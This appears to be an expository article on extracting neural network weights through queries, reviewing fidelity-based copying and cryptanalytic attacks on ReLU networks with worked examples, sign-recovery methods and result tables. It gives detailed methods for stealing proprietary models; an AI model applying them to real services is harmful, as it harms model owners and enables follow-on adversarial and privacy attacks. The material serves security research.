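# High-fidelity and cryptanalytic extraction of neural network weights

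## Copying a model's accuracy, its answers or its weights (2019–2020)

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model by someone who can use it but cannot look inside it. Many companies offer models as online services. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and gets back an output, such as a label with a confidence score, while the numbers the model uses to compute that output stay on the company's servers. An attacker who collects enough inputs and outputs can often train a copy that behaves much like the original, and under favourable conditions can calculate the hidden numbers. The model under attack is called the victim model. A query is one input to the victim model, together with the output it returns.

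Most attempts to calculate the hidden numbers concern fully connected ReLU networks. Such a network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds one further number, its bias. In the hidden layers (all layers but the last) the neuron then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active on a given input if its weighted sum is positive, and inactive if the sum is negative. With one hidden layer, the whole computation is

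f(x) = A₂ · ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂

where the matrices A₁ and A₂ hold the weights and the vectors b₁ and b₂ hold the biases. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector is an affine map, so a deeper network simply alternates affine maps and ReLUs. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the output is an affine function of the input. The network's graph is therefore a patchwork of flat pieces.

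The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Papers describe a network's shape by its layer widths. For example, 784-128-1 means 784 inputs (the pixels of a 28 × 28 image), one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. Even this small network has 100,480 weights and 129 biases.

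### Three goals for a copy

Whether a copy is successful depends on what the attacker wants it for. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019, published at USENIX Security 2020), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguished three goals. Below, O is the victim model and Ô is the copy.

- Task accuracy: the copy should give the right label. The attacker maximises Pr[argmax Ô(x) = y], where x is an input from the task and y its true label.
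- Fidelity: the copy should give the same label as the victim model, mistakes included. The attacker maximises Pr[argmax Ô(x) = argmax O(x)] over whatever distribution of inputs matters for the purpose.
- Functional equivalence: Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x.

A thief who wants to stop paying for the service, or to sell a rival one, needs only accuracy. Fidelity matters for what the paper calls reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare a second attack. One such attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to cause a wrong output. The attacker can search for them on the copy, and the closer the copy is to the victim model, the more of them will also work on the victim. A closer copy also helps with membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

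A copy can match the victim model's accuracy without matching its answers, because the two models can make mistakes on different inputs. Suppose each is right on 90% of 10,000 test inputs, so each makes 1,000 mistakes. If they make mistakes on the same inputs, with the same wrong labels, they agree on every input and fidelity is 100%. If their mistakes do not overlap, they disagree on 2,000 inputs and fidelity is 80%. High fidelity does limit the difference in accuracy, since a copy that agrees with the victim on 99% of inputs can differ from it in accuracy by at most one percentage point.

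Accuracy and fidelity can also diverge in language models. In the benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), the Model Leeching attack, which trains the copy on answers stripped of the surrounding text, came close to the best task accuracy but had the lowest fidelity of all the attacks.

### Why the literal weights stay hidden

Functional equivalence is the strongest goal on the list because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and an attacker cannot tell them apart by querying the model. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their weights, does not change the function, and a layer of 128 neurons has 128! possible orderings, a number with 216 digits. Adding a dead neuron, one that never contributes to the output, does not change the function either.

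Rescaling is the symmetry that matters most for the attacks on ReLU networks. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, doesn't change the network's output. For example, 5 · ReLU(2x − 4y + 6) and 10 · ReLU(x − 2y + 3) are the same function. The factor must be positive because a negative one would swap the inputs on which the neuron is active with those on which it is inactive, so an attacker has to find the sign of the factor.

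Mathematicians asked whether such symmetries are the only ambiguity long before the ReLU era. In *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, Fefferman (1994) studied networks of any depth whose neurons apply the function tanh(z/2). He proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, two such networks with the same outputs on all inputs have the same depth, widths and weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. Flipping signs can leave the outputs unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). According to *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020), this was the first known identification result for networks of several layers.

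Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. They reduce the problem to a network with a single input t and let t take complex values. The function tanh(z/2) becomes infinite at the odd multiples of πi, so each first-layer neuron has an evenly spaced row of such points, called poles. The row's spacing and position give the neuron's weight and bias up to sign. The poles of second-layer neurons crowd around each first-layer pole, those of the third layer crowd around these, and so on. The number of levels of crowding gives the depth, and the pattern at each level gives that layer's weights. The argument assumes perfect knowledge of the output everywhere, so it proves uniqueness but does not provide a usable attack. It also does not carry over to ReLU, whose sharp corner rules out this kind of complex analysis.

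### Training a copy on the victim model's labels

In the usual attack, the attacker gathers unlabelled inputs, queries the victim model for their labels and trains a new network on the result, without trying to find the victim model's weights. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on 1 billion Instagram images. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, the classifier's top five guesses included the right class for 97.2% of images. The attacker had only the 1.3 million public ImageNet training images. A large network trained on ImageNet's own labels reached 93.70% top-five accuracy, and the same network trained on the victim model's probabilities reached 94.26%. With only a tenth of the images, the gain was larger, from 83.50% to 84.81%. Training on the victim model's outputs therefore produced a more accurate network than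 training on the official labels, but the copy trained on all the images was still about three percentage points less accurate than the original.

Queries cost money and may attract attention, but an attacker may need only a few hundred. MixMatch is a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, by guessing their labels and training on the guesses. With 250 queries, it produced a copy with 95.82% accuracy on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), compared with 97.36% for the victim model. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), the copy reached 87.98%, compared with 95.75%. Ordinary training needed more than 4,000 queries to match these results on either dataset. The attacker in this test had all the victim model's training images, without labels, which is a generous assumption.

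### The randomness experiment

Even with every advantage, a learning-based attack may not reach functional equivalence, because two training runs on identical data normally produce different networks. The starting weights and the order of the training data are random, and graphics processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They repeated the training with the random seeds fixed or free, ten runs per setting, and recorded how often the models agreed.

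| Inputs | Both seeds fixed | Only data order fixed | Only starting weights fixed | Nothing fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniformly random inputs | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

The models were about 90% accurate on the test images. Fixing both seeds raised their agreement on those images by only 0.3 points, so the remaining rounding differences were enough by themselves to make the runs diverge. The models agreed far less often on inputs that were not natural images, which is a problem for a reconnaissance attacker, who may care about exactly those inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that return explanations with their outputs, similarly warns that a copied decision tree with high fidelity on natural test data can miss branches that the data never reach.

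From experiments on one small task with one training method, Jagielski and colleagues (2020) concluded that even an attacker with the exact training set could not exceed roughly 93.4% fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still cites that figure as the maximum reached, but it is not a general limit, since the 2020 paper also reports a MixMatch copy with 97.61% fidelity on SVHN.

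Rounding noise can also be removed. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 1.61-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can replay any step on different hardware and get a bit-identical result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among systems with fully deterministic training. With such tools, a person who has the data, its order, the seeds and the code could regenerate a network exactly. An ordinary attacker has none of these, so the practical obstacle remains for extraction by query.

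### Has the ceiling held?

Fidelity has varied with the task and the quality of the victim model. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers with 45,000 queries each, using the original training images and the victim model's own architecture. The victims were 91.8%, 93.6% and 97.1% accurate, and the copies reached 90.6%, 93.5% and 96.8% fidelity. Each copy's fidelity was close to its victim's accuracy because the copies reproduced 95–98% of the victims' correct labels but only 21–51% of the wrong ones. One copy was more accurate than its victim, at 96.7% against 93.6%, and lost fidelity by correctly labelling images that the victim got wrong.

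Oliynyk and colleagues infer that the victim model's accuracy limits fidelity. That seems right as a tendency, but fidelity can exceed the victim's accuracy. One of their own copies agreed with the 91.76%-accurate victim on 91.95% of inputs, and the Fashion-MNIST models of 2020 agreed more often than they were right. Fidelity is much lower on harder tasks. In *ADS-C* (2026), copies of undefended classifiers agreed with the original on 83% of CIFAR-10 inputs and 49% of inputs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

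Research on distillation, where a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher" with the owner's consent, suggests something similar. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models, many of them with the teacher's architecture and starting weights. The students were often only marginally closer to the teacher than control models that never saw its outputs. Where the gain was clear, it was larger on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct labels. This is compatible with Oliynyk and colleagues' finding. Any competent model already agrees with the teacher on most of the correct labels, so the teacher has more influence on which mistakes the student makes, even if the student doesn't copy many of the teacher's own.

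High-fidelity extraction can also leave individual outputs uncertain. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted a chest X-ray classifier with about 96% fidelity, then generated thousands of slightly perturbed versions of the copy with nearly the same fidelity. Even at the mildest perturbation, for about 30% of the test images, at least one of 5,000 versions contradicted the copy. Counting a disagreement from any of so many versions tends to give a large figure, and no single version differed from the copy on more than 4.35% of images. Still, the queries had not determined which version was right.

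*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) is the one real exception to the claim that training cannot recover the weights. The method trains many students, each several times wider than the victim model, to imitate the victim's logits. Copies of the victim's neurons recur across the students, while superfluous neurons differ from student to student, so clustering can pick out the copies. The method recovered the weights of 118 out of 150 small artificial networks, with errors at the limit of machine precision. It also reconstructed a 784-30-30-30-10 network with low error and four surplus neurons. It does not yet work on larger networks, because training students to imitate the victim almost perfectly takes too much computation. The weaker form of the 2020 observation, that training produces a good imitation but not an equivalent network, therefore still holds for networks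 of ordinary size.

### Proofs that extraction is hard, and why they offer little protection

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some networks resist every attack by query. Three ReLU neurons can produce a bump, a function that is positive between two values a and b and zero elsewhere:

ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2 · ReLU(x − (a + b)/2)

A network can add together k such bumps, one for each of k input coordinates and each scaled to height 1, then subtract k − 1 and apply a final ReLU. Its output is positive only inside a small box where all k bumps are positive. If each coordinate can take p values, there are about pᵏ possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so an attacker may need on the order of pᵏ queries. With k = 10, the network has only 30 neurons in its first layer, but for 8-bit pixels (p = 256) the attack could take 2⁸⁰ queries, or some 38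 billion years at a million queries a second.

Their second theorem is that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent, given the weights of both, is NP-hard, so no efficient general method for checking a copy exists unless P = NP. The proof builds a network whose output is zero unless some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a target. Telling this network apart from the constant zero network therefore requires solving subset sum, a classic hard problem. The third result, which they take from earlier work by Das and colleagues, applies to learning algorithms that use their data only through noisy averages, including gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. To learn deep networks with random weights, such algorithms need a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth.

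These results concern worst-case networks, which look nothing like a useful model. The box network is zero on all but a 2⁻⁸⁰ share of its inputs, so a function that always returns zero copies it with almost perfect fidelity. A network trained to classify images has to respond to ordinary inputs, and most of its neurons switch between active and inactive at inputs an attacker can find. The NP-hardness result means that testing whether two arbitrary networks are equivalent is hard in general, but an attacker can recover the right weights without having to prove it.

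Blum and Rivest proved in an older theorem that deciding whether any three-neuron network fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. This doesn't protect networks from extraction either, but for a different reason. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) that the theorem applies when the list is fixed, whereas an extraction attacker chooses the inputs. The bound on learning from averages has a similar gap, because an attacker can examine single outputs at full precision. The 2020 paper's direct attack does this when it computes weights from changes in the output's slope.

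## Recovering weights from changes of slope (2020)

Along any straight line through the input space, the output of a ReLU network consists of straight segments that meet where a neuron switches between active and inactive. An input at which exactly one neuron's weighted sum is zero is called a critical point. The other neurons contribute the same slope just on either side of it, so when an attacker subtracts one slope from the other, their contributions cancel and the difference depends only on that one neuron.

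In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) developed this idea for networks with one hidden layer. They were concerned with services that explain a prediction by showing how strongly each input feature affects it. The simplest such explanation is the gradient, the output's slope in every input direction. The gradients on the two sides of a critical point differ by the neuron's incoming weights times its outgoing weight, up to sign. Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker who can query gradients needs on the order of h log h queries for h hidden neurons, provided the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. An attacker without gradients can estimate them from ordinary outputs, which takes about d times as many queries for d inputs. Jagielski and colleagues turned this output-based method into a working attack.

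### One hidden layer, step by step

Take a victim model with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · ReLU(3x₁ − 6x₂ + 3) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

The attacker knows the network's shape but none of the numbers, and starts by looking for corners along a line. One way is bisection, where the attacker compares the slopes at two points and keeps halving the stretch between them as long as the slopes differ. This takes about one query per bit of precision. The two-line test of Jagielski and colleagues needs far fewer queries. The attacker measures the output and its slope at both ends of a stretch, extends the two straight lines until they meet, and queries the victim there. On the line x₂ = 1, the output is −2 with slope −1 at x₁ = 0, and 7 with slope 5 at x₁ = 3. The two lines meet at x₁ = 1, at an output of −3. The victim returns −3 at (1, 1), so the attacker accepts (1, 1) as a critical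 point. A different value would mean several corners, and the attacker would split the stretch and try again.

The test can wrongly accept a point that has no corner. If the stretch starts at x₁ = −4 instead, it contains two corners, at −2 and 1, but the outer lines meet at x₁ = 1.6. The test accepts that point because the victim's output there lies on the right-hand line. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, acknowledge this kind of error and found it rare in practice. The next step would also reveal this particular error, because the slope doesn't change at x₁ = 1.6.

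At a critical point x, three queries give the difference between the slopes on the two sides in any direction Δ, for a small step ε:

D(Δ) = [f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε

At (1, 1), the slope along x₁ is −1 on one side and 5 on the other, a difference of 6. Along x₂, the slopes are −13 and −1, a difference of 12. In general, the difference in slope along a direction Δ is D(Δ) = g · |a · Δ|, where a is the neuron's vector of incoming weights and g is its outgoing weight. Since g is the same in every direction, it cancels when we divide 6 by 12, so the magnitudes of the two incoming weights are in the ratio 1:2.

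To find out whether the two weights have the same sign, the attacker changes both inputs together by measuring along (1, 1). If the signs matched, the difference would be 6 + 12 = 18. The measured difference is 6, so the signs are opposite. The neuron's signature, meaning its incoming weights up to one unknown factor, is therefore (1, −2). The weighted sum plus the bias is zero at the critical point, so 1 − 2 + b = 0 and b = 1 on the same scale.

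The signature fixes the boundary x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0 but not the side on which the neuron is active, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) change slope by the same amount at zero. To find the active side, the attacker moves the input in a direction that changes this neuron's sum and no other. Suppose the same procedure has already given the second neuron's signature, (1, 1) with bias 1. Moving from (1, 1) by (1/3, −1/3) raises x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 from 0 to 1 and leaves x₁ + x₂ + 1 unchanged. The output rises from −3 to 3. The opposite move leaves the output at −3, since a ReLU outputs zero for both −1 and 0. The neuron is therefore active where x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 is positive. Jagielski and colleagues do this with three queries per neuron, starting from an input at which the products of the inputs and the recovered weights sum to zero for every neuron. Their method works only if the network has fewer hidden neurons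 than inputs.

Only the last layer remains. The attacker can now compute both hidden values, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), for any input, and looks for numbers with f = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b. Three queries are enough:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| (4/3, 2/3) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

These give b = 0, w₂ = −1 and w₁ = 6. The copy, 6 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), is functionally equivalent to the victim model. In a real attack the measurements contain small errors, so the attacker uses more inputs than unknowns and solves by least squares.

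### The direct attack and its repair

Jagielski and colleagues ran this attack on networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They also tested a hybrid version that uses training to correct the extracted weights. The table gives the share of test images to which the copy and the victim gave the same label. A dash means the paper's results table for that method has no entry for that network size.

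| Parameters | Direct attack | Hybrid attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 100% | – | 2^17.2 |
| 25,000 | 100% | – | 2^18.2 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 100% | 2^19.2 |
| 100,000 | 99.98% | 100% | 2^20.2 |
| 200,000 | – | 99.95% | 2^21.2 |
| 400,000 | – | 99.31% | 2^22.2 |

The attack uses about 12 queries per parameter at every network size, which is close to the best possible, since each query returns only a few numbers. The recovered first-layer weights were correct to 23 bits on average. Their average error was 0.0000009, compared with 0.0025 for an earlier attack that measured a processor's electromagnetic emissions on a network of similar size.

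The losses at larger sizes occur because roughly one slope estimate in 10,000 is badly wrong and corrupts one weight. That weight alone would have little effect, but the attacker uses it to compute the neuron's bias, and a wrong bias affects the neuron on every input. The hybrid attack therefore keeps the extracted first-layer weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn a correction to the biases, along with the whole last layer. With the first-layer weights fixed, training has far fewer ways to arrive at a different network. In one bad case, this raised the fidelity of a 128-neuron copy from 80% to 99.75%.

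### Telling the layers apart

The direct attack works only on networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the line search returns critical points from all layers mixed together, and the attacker can't set a deeper neuron's inputs directly. Small errors in one layer also grow in the next.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, sort the neurons by the shape of their boundaries. A first-layer neuron's boundary is a hyperplane that runs through the whole input space. A deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, because the earlier neuron switches on or off there and changes what the deeper one receives. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons. Rolnick and Körding proved that, under certain conditions, this method recovers networks of any depth, including the number and width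 of the layers. One condition is that the boundaries of connected neurons cross. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

Carlini and colleagues treated model extraction as a cryptanalysis problem. A cipher encrypts plaintexts with a secret key, and it should keep that key safe even from an attacker who can choose plaintexts and see their encryptions. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the key and the queries to the chosen plaintexts. Carlini and colleagues argued that it would be very surprising if networks resisted such attacks, since cryptographers needed decades to build ciphers that do and nobody designs networks to resist them. Their attack resembles differential cryptanalysis, which compares the encryptions of slightly different plaintexts, and it removes a network's layers one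 at a time, as a cryptanalyst removes the rounds of a cipher. One difference that matters in practice is that ciphers work with exact integers, while networks work with rounded real numbers.

To tell the layers apart, Carlini and colleagues treat every critical point as if it belonged to the first layer and compute a signature from it. For a first-layer neuron, the deeper layers only multiply all the slope differences by a common factor, which cancels in the ratios. Two critical points of the same neuron therefore give the same signature. A second-layer neuron receives the input through the active first-layer neurons, which vary with the input, so its critical points generally give different signatures. The attacker collects enough critical points to have at least two for each neuron and keeps the signatures that recur.

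Once the first layer is complete, signs included, the attacker can compute its output for any input and treat the second layer as the new first layer. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. The attacker can't change one hidden value at a time, so they take small random steps in the input instead. For each step, they calculate the resulting change in the hidden values and measure the slope difference. Each step gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, and enough of these equations determine the signature.

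A single critical point usually gives only part of a neuron's weight vector, because on average about half of the neurons in the previous layer are inactive there and the weights on their connections have no effect. Suppose one critical point gives (2, 4, ?, −6, ?) and another gives (1, 2, 5, ?, 3). The first two entries have the same ratio in both, so the two vectors probably belong to the same neuron. Halving the first vector and filling the gaps from the second gives (1, 2, 5, −3, 3). If the shared entries had different ratios, the critical points would belong to different neurons.

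Rounding errors would still stop the attack after a couple of layers. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. They therefore refine each layer before moving to the next. The attacker uses the rough copy to calculate where a neuron's critical points should be, then searches for the victim's true critical point near each one. The true points all satisfy one linear equation, whose coefficients are the neuron's weights and bias. Solving for these coefficients reduces their relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better. Some searches find a different neuron's critical point, so the attacker uses a solving method that tolerates outliers.

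### What the attack recovered

Agreement on labels is too coarse to measure copies this precise. Carlini and colleagues call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S.

With δ = 0, the outputs never differ by more than ε. Finding the smallest such ε is NP-hard, so they calculate an upper bound by comparing the copy's weights with the true ones, layer by layer. The table shows this bound for their attack and for the best earlier one. The earlier attack is Jagielski and colleagues' for the networks with 784 inputs and Rolnick and Körding's for those with 10.

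| Network | Weights | Queries | Worst-case error | Queries, earlier attack | Worst-case error, earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 | 2^-27.4 | 2^18.2 | 2^4.5 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 | 2^-24.7 | 2^20.2 | 2^5.1 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2^16.0 | 2^-38.0 | 2^22 | 2^-3.4 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 2^17.1 | 2^-38.7 | 2^25 | failed |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 | 2^-23.4 | – | – |
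| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 | 2^-40.4 | – | – |

(The paper lists 420 parameters for 10-20-20-1, but the layer widths give 620 weights.)

On the 784-128-1 network, the attack took about three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output is within about 0.00000004 of the victim's everywhere on the test domain. The earlier direct attack used fewer queries on this network, but its error bound is about 34, although such copies get nearly every test label right. The new attack saved queries on the deeper networks. On 10-10-10-1, it used 64 times fewer than Rolnick and Körding's method, which failed in all ten attempts on 10-20-20-1.

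The deep networks in the table were small. The largest with two or more hidden layers has 4,020 weights, and the network with 100,480 weights has only one hidden layer. Neither time nor queries were the obstacle at this size. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, reran the 2020 attack on three of the deep networks, and it took between 17 and 67 seconds on each.

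### What the attack takes for granted

Carlini and colleagues state their assumptions openly, and each one supports a particular step.

- Known architecture: the attacker has to know how many signatures to keep in each layer, because deeper neurons occasionally produce matching vectors too. Shen and colleagues removed this assumption in practice by trying one width after another. If the guess is too large, for example, the signatures recovered in the next layer end in a run of zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist.
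- Any real-valued input: the attacker must be able to query points calculated to many decimal places, most of which look nothing like real data. A service that accepted only images with 256 brightness levels would rule out the tiny steps.
- Raw outputs: the attacker computes every slope from the output's numerical value. Carlini and colleagues say that returning only the label, or adding noise, easily breaks their attack.
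- 64-bit arithmetic: a slope estimate subtracts two nearly equal outputs and divides by a small distance, which magnifies rounding errors.
- ReLU neurons: without corners there are no critical points. Carlini and colleagues considered this the only fundamental assumption, although other functions made of straight pieces would also do.

The arithmetic assumption matters because small errors in the outputs can cause much larger errors in the measured slopes. Abad, Carlet and colleagues point out in *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) that if each output is off by at most η, a slope measured over a distance L can be off by 2η/L. For outputs near 1, rounding to 32 bits gives an η of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a slope measured over a distance of 10⁻⁴ can be off by 0.001. With 64 bits, the error is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹². When a network has several outputs, Abad and colleagues recover some of the lost precision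 by combining estimates from all of them. Every output changes slope at the same critical point and gives its own estimate of the same signature, so this reduces the error without extra queries. The improvement was clearest in 32-bit arithmetic.

### The missing signs

The attack still needs the sign of every neuron before it can peel off a layer. In the worked example, the attacker found a move that changed one neuron's sum without changing the other's. Deeper in the network such a move may not exist, because the values that reach a hidden layer have already passed through ReLUs and can't be negative. Carlini and colleagues could use the simple test only on networks they call sufficiently contractive. No layer in such a network can be wider than the one before, but meeting that condition isn't enough. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that in practice each layer must be about half as wide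 as the one before, because half of the neurons are inactive at any given input. The 80-40-20-1 network has this shape.

For other networks, Carlini and colleagues try all 2^n combinations of signs for the n neurons of the current layer. They first pick one neuron in the next layer and follow its boundary around the bends, collecting critical points until each neuron of the current layer is active at some of them and inactive at others. For each combination of signs, they then compute the current layer's outputs h at these points. Some weight vector w and bias b satisfy w · h + b = 0 at every point if the signs are right, but almost certainly not if they are wrong.

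The number of queries grows only linearly, but the computation doubles with every additional neuron. Carlini and colleagues conceded that almost all interesting networks are expansive, meaning that some layer is wider than its input, so an attacker would normally need the slow method. A computer can check the roughly one million sign combinations of a 20-neuron layer, but a 256-neuron layer has 2^256, or about 10⁷⁷. This search limited the attack to networks with at most a few tens of neurons in each layer after the first, until Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time in 2023.

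## Recovering signs in polynomial time and reaching deeper layers (2023–2026)

Canales-Martínez and colleagues (online 2023; Eurocrypt 2024) replaced the search over 2ⁿ sign combinations with three much faster methods. All three assume that the attacker sees full numerical outputs, has fully recovered the earlier layers and knows the signatures of the current layer. The attacker can then calculate how a small change in the input changes each neuron's weighted sum, up to that neuron's unknown factor.

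### Three ways to find the signs

The system-of-equations method finds all the signs of a layer at once. For a small move Δ from an input x, the output changes by

f(x + Δ) − f(x) = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + cₙeₙ

where eₖ is the change in neuron k's weighted sum and cₖ is the neuron's unknown effect on the output. An inactive neuron has no effect, so its c is zero. Take a layer with two neurons. One move changes their sums by 1 and 2 and the output by 6, while another changes the sums by 1 and −1 and the output by −3. Solving c₁ + 2c₂ = 6 and c₁ − c₂ = −3 gives c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 3, so at x neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active. The attacker then picks the sign that makes neuron 1's weighted sum negative at x and neuron 2's positive.

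This takes only n + 1 queries for n neurons, but the attacker must be able to change the n sums in n independent ways. That is usually possible in the first two hidden layers if the network doesn't widen there. In later layers, inactive neurons block small changes, so the method usually needs the same steep narrowing as the simple sign test of 2020.

The number of independent directions in which an attacker can move a layer's inputs can't exceed the number of active neurons in any earlier layer. In a 3072-256^(8)-10 network, Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured an average of 127 directions after the first hidden layer, 80 after the second, 71 after the third and 68 after each later layer. The number levels off rather than halving at each layer because each layer's weights spread the surviving directions over all 256 neurons. Even if half of those neurons are inactive, the other half can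 still carry 68 independent directions. However, these directions give only 68 equations, which are far too few to solve for 256 unknowns.

The neuron wiggle works with this limited control. The attacker starts at a critical point of one neuron, the target, and moves the input slightly in the direction that changes the target's weighted sum the most, then equally far in the opposite direction. The target affects the output only on its active side. The other neurons respond equally to both moves, so the side with the larger change in output is probably the active one.

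The comparison can go wrong when the other neurons partly cancel the target's contribution. Suppose the target contributes 5 and the others contribute −2 in total. The output then changes in magnitude by 3 on the active side and 2 on the inactive side, so the attacker chooses correctly. If the others contribute −3, the changes are 2 and 3, and the attacker chooses the wrong side. When the contributions have opposite signs, the attacker chooses correctly only if the target's is more than twice as large as the others' total.

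At a different critical point, different neurons in later layers are active, so the contributions change. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore decide each neuron's sign by a vote over 200 critical points, which for a layer of 256 neurons replaces a search over 2²⁵⁶ combinations. With three queries at each point, such a layer requires 3 × 200 × 256 = 153,600 queries, plus those needed to find the critical points.

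By their rough estimate, with d directions of control in a layer of n neurons, the target's contribution shrinks to √(d/n) of its full size, or about half for 68 directions and 256 neurons. The wiggle becomes unreliable if a layer is much wider than an earlier one. It also works poorly on narrow layers, because a move aimed at one neuron tends to change the others too.

Voting doesn't help in the last hidden layer, where each neuron affects the output through a fixed outgoing weight. The last-hidden-layer method uses these weights to recover the signs. The attacker first measures each weight from the change in slope at a critical point. This change is the same whichever side of the point is active. At any other input, each neuron can contribute only one of two known amounts, depending on its sign. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the n unknown signs and the output bias, and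 n + 1 equations determine them all.

| Method | Where it works | Queries for 256 neurons | Layers attacked in the CIFAR-10 test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of equations | Layers whose neurons the attacker can change independently | 257 | 1–2 | 16 s per layer |
| Neuron wiggle | Layers before the last hidden one, if not too narrow or too expansive | 153,600 | 3–7 | 234 s per neuron |
| Last hidden layer | Last hidden layer only | 1,025 | 8 | 189 s |

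The test network was the 3072-256^(8)-10 classifier, which has 1,249,802 parameters and labels 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimated from the times per neuron that a computer with 256 cores could find all 2,048 signs in about 32 minutes. The wiggle got three signs in layer 7 wrong, all in low-confidence votes (one was 105 to 95). They expected that using more critical points would correct these errors.

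The researchers supplied the signatures, so the attack had to find only one bit for each neuron. It is often wrongly cited as an end-to-end extraction. Their wording encourages this misreading, since they write that 64-bit arithmetic was enough "to extract the full-sized CIFAR10 network".

### Signatures as the bottleneck

Foerster and colleagues ran both steps together in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, presented at NeurIPS 2024. They extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. They made sign recovery up to 14.8 times faster and found that recovering signatures, rather than signs, was the bottleneck. On a 784-16^(8)-1 network, they had recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer when they stopped after 36 hours.

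For some neurons, the vote stays close to even no matter how many critical points the attacker adds, typically because another neuron has similar weights and responds to the same moves. The attacker can't just guess these signs, because a single wrong one usually ruins signature recovery in the next layer. Foerster and colleagues recommended trying every sign combination for neurons whose leading sign has less than 75% of the votes, which is practical for up to about ten neurons.

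*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025; Eurocrypt 2026) explained why signature recovery stalled. Two errors in the 2020 procedure rarely matter in shallow networks but become common in deeper ones, and more computing time does not correct them.

One obstacle is rank deficiency, meaning too few independent equations. To find a neuron's incoming weights at a critical point, the attacker needs one independent equation for each active neuron in the previous layer. If only two neurons are active in the first hidden layer and three in the second, the attacker can change the second layer's values in only two independent ways and can't solve for three weights. The original attack returned a wrong signature in such cases. In the fourth layer of a 784-8^(8)-1 network, only about 6% of critical points gave enough equations.

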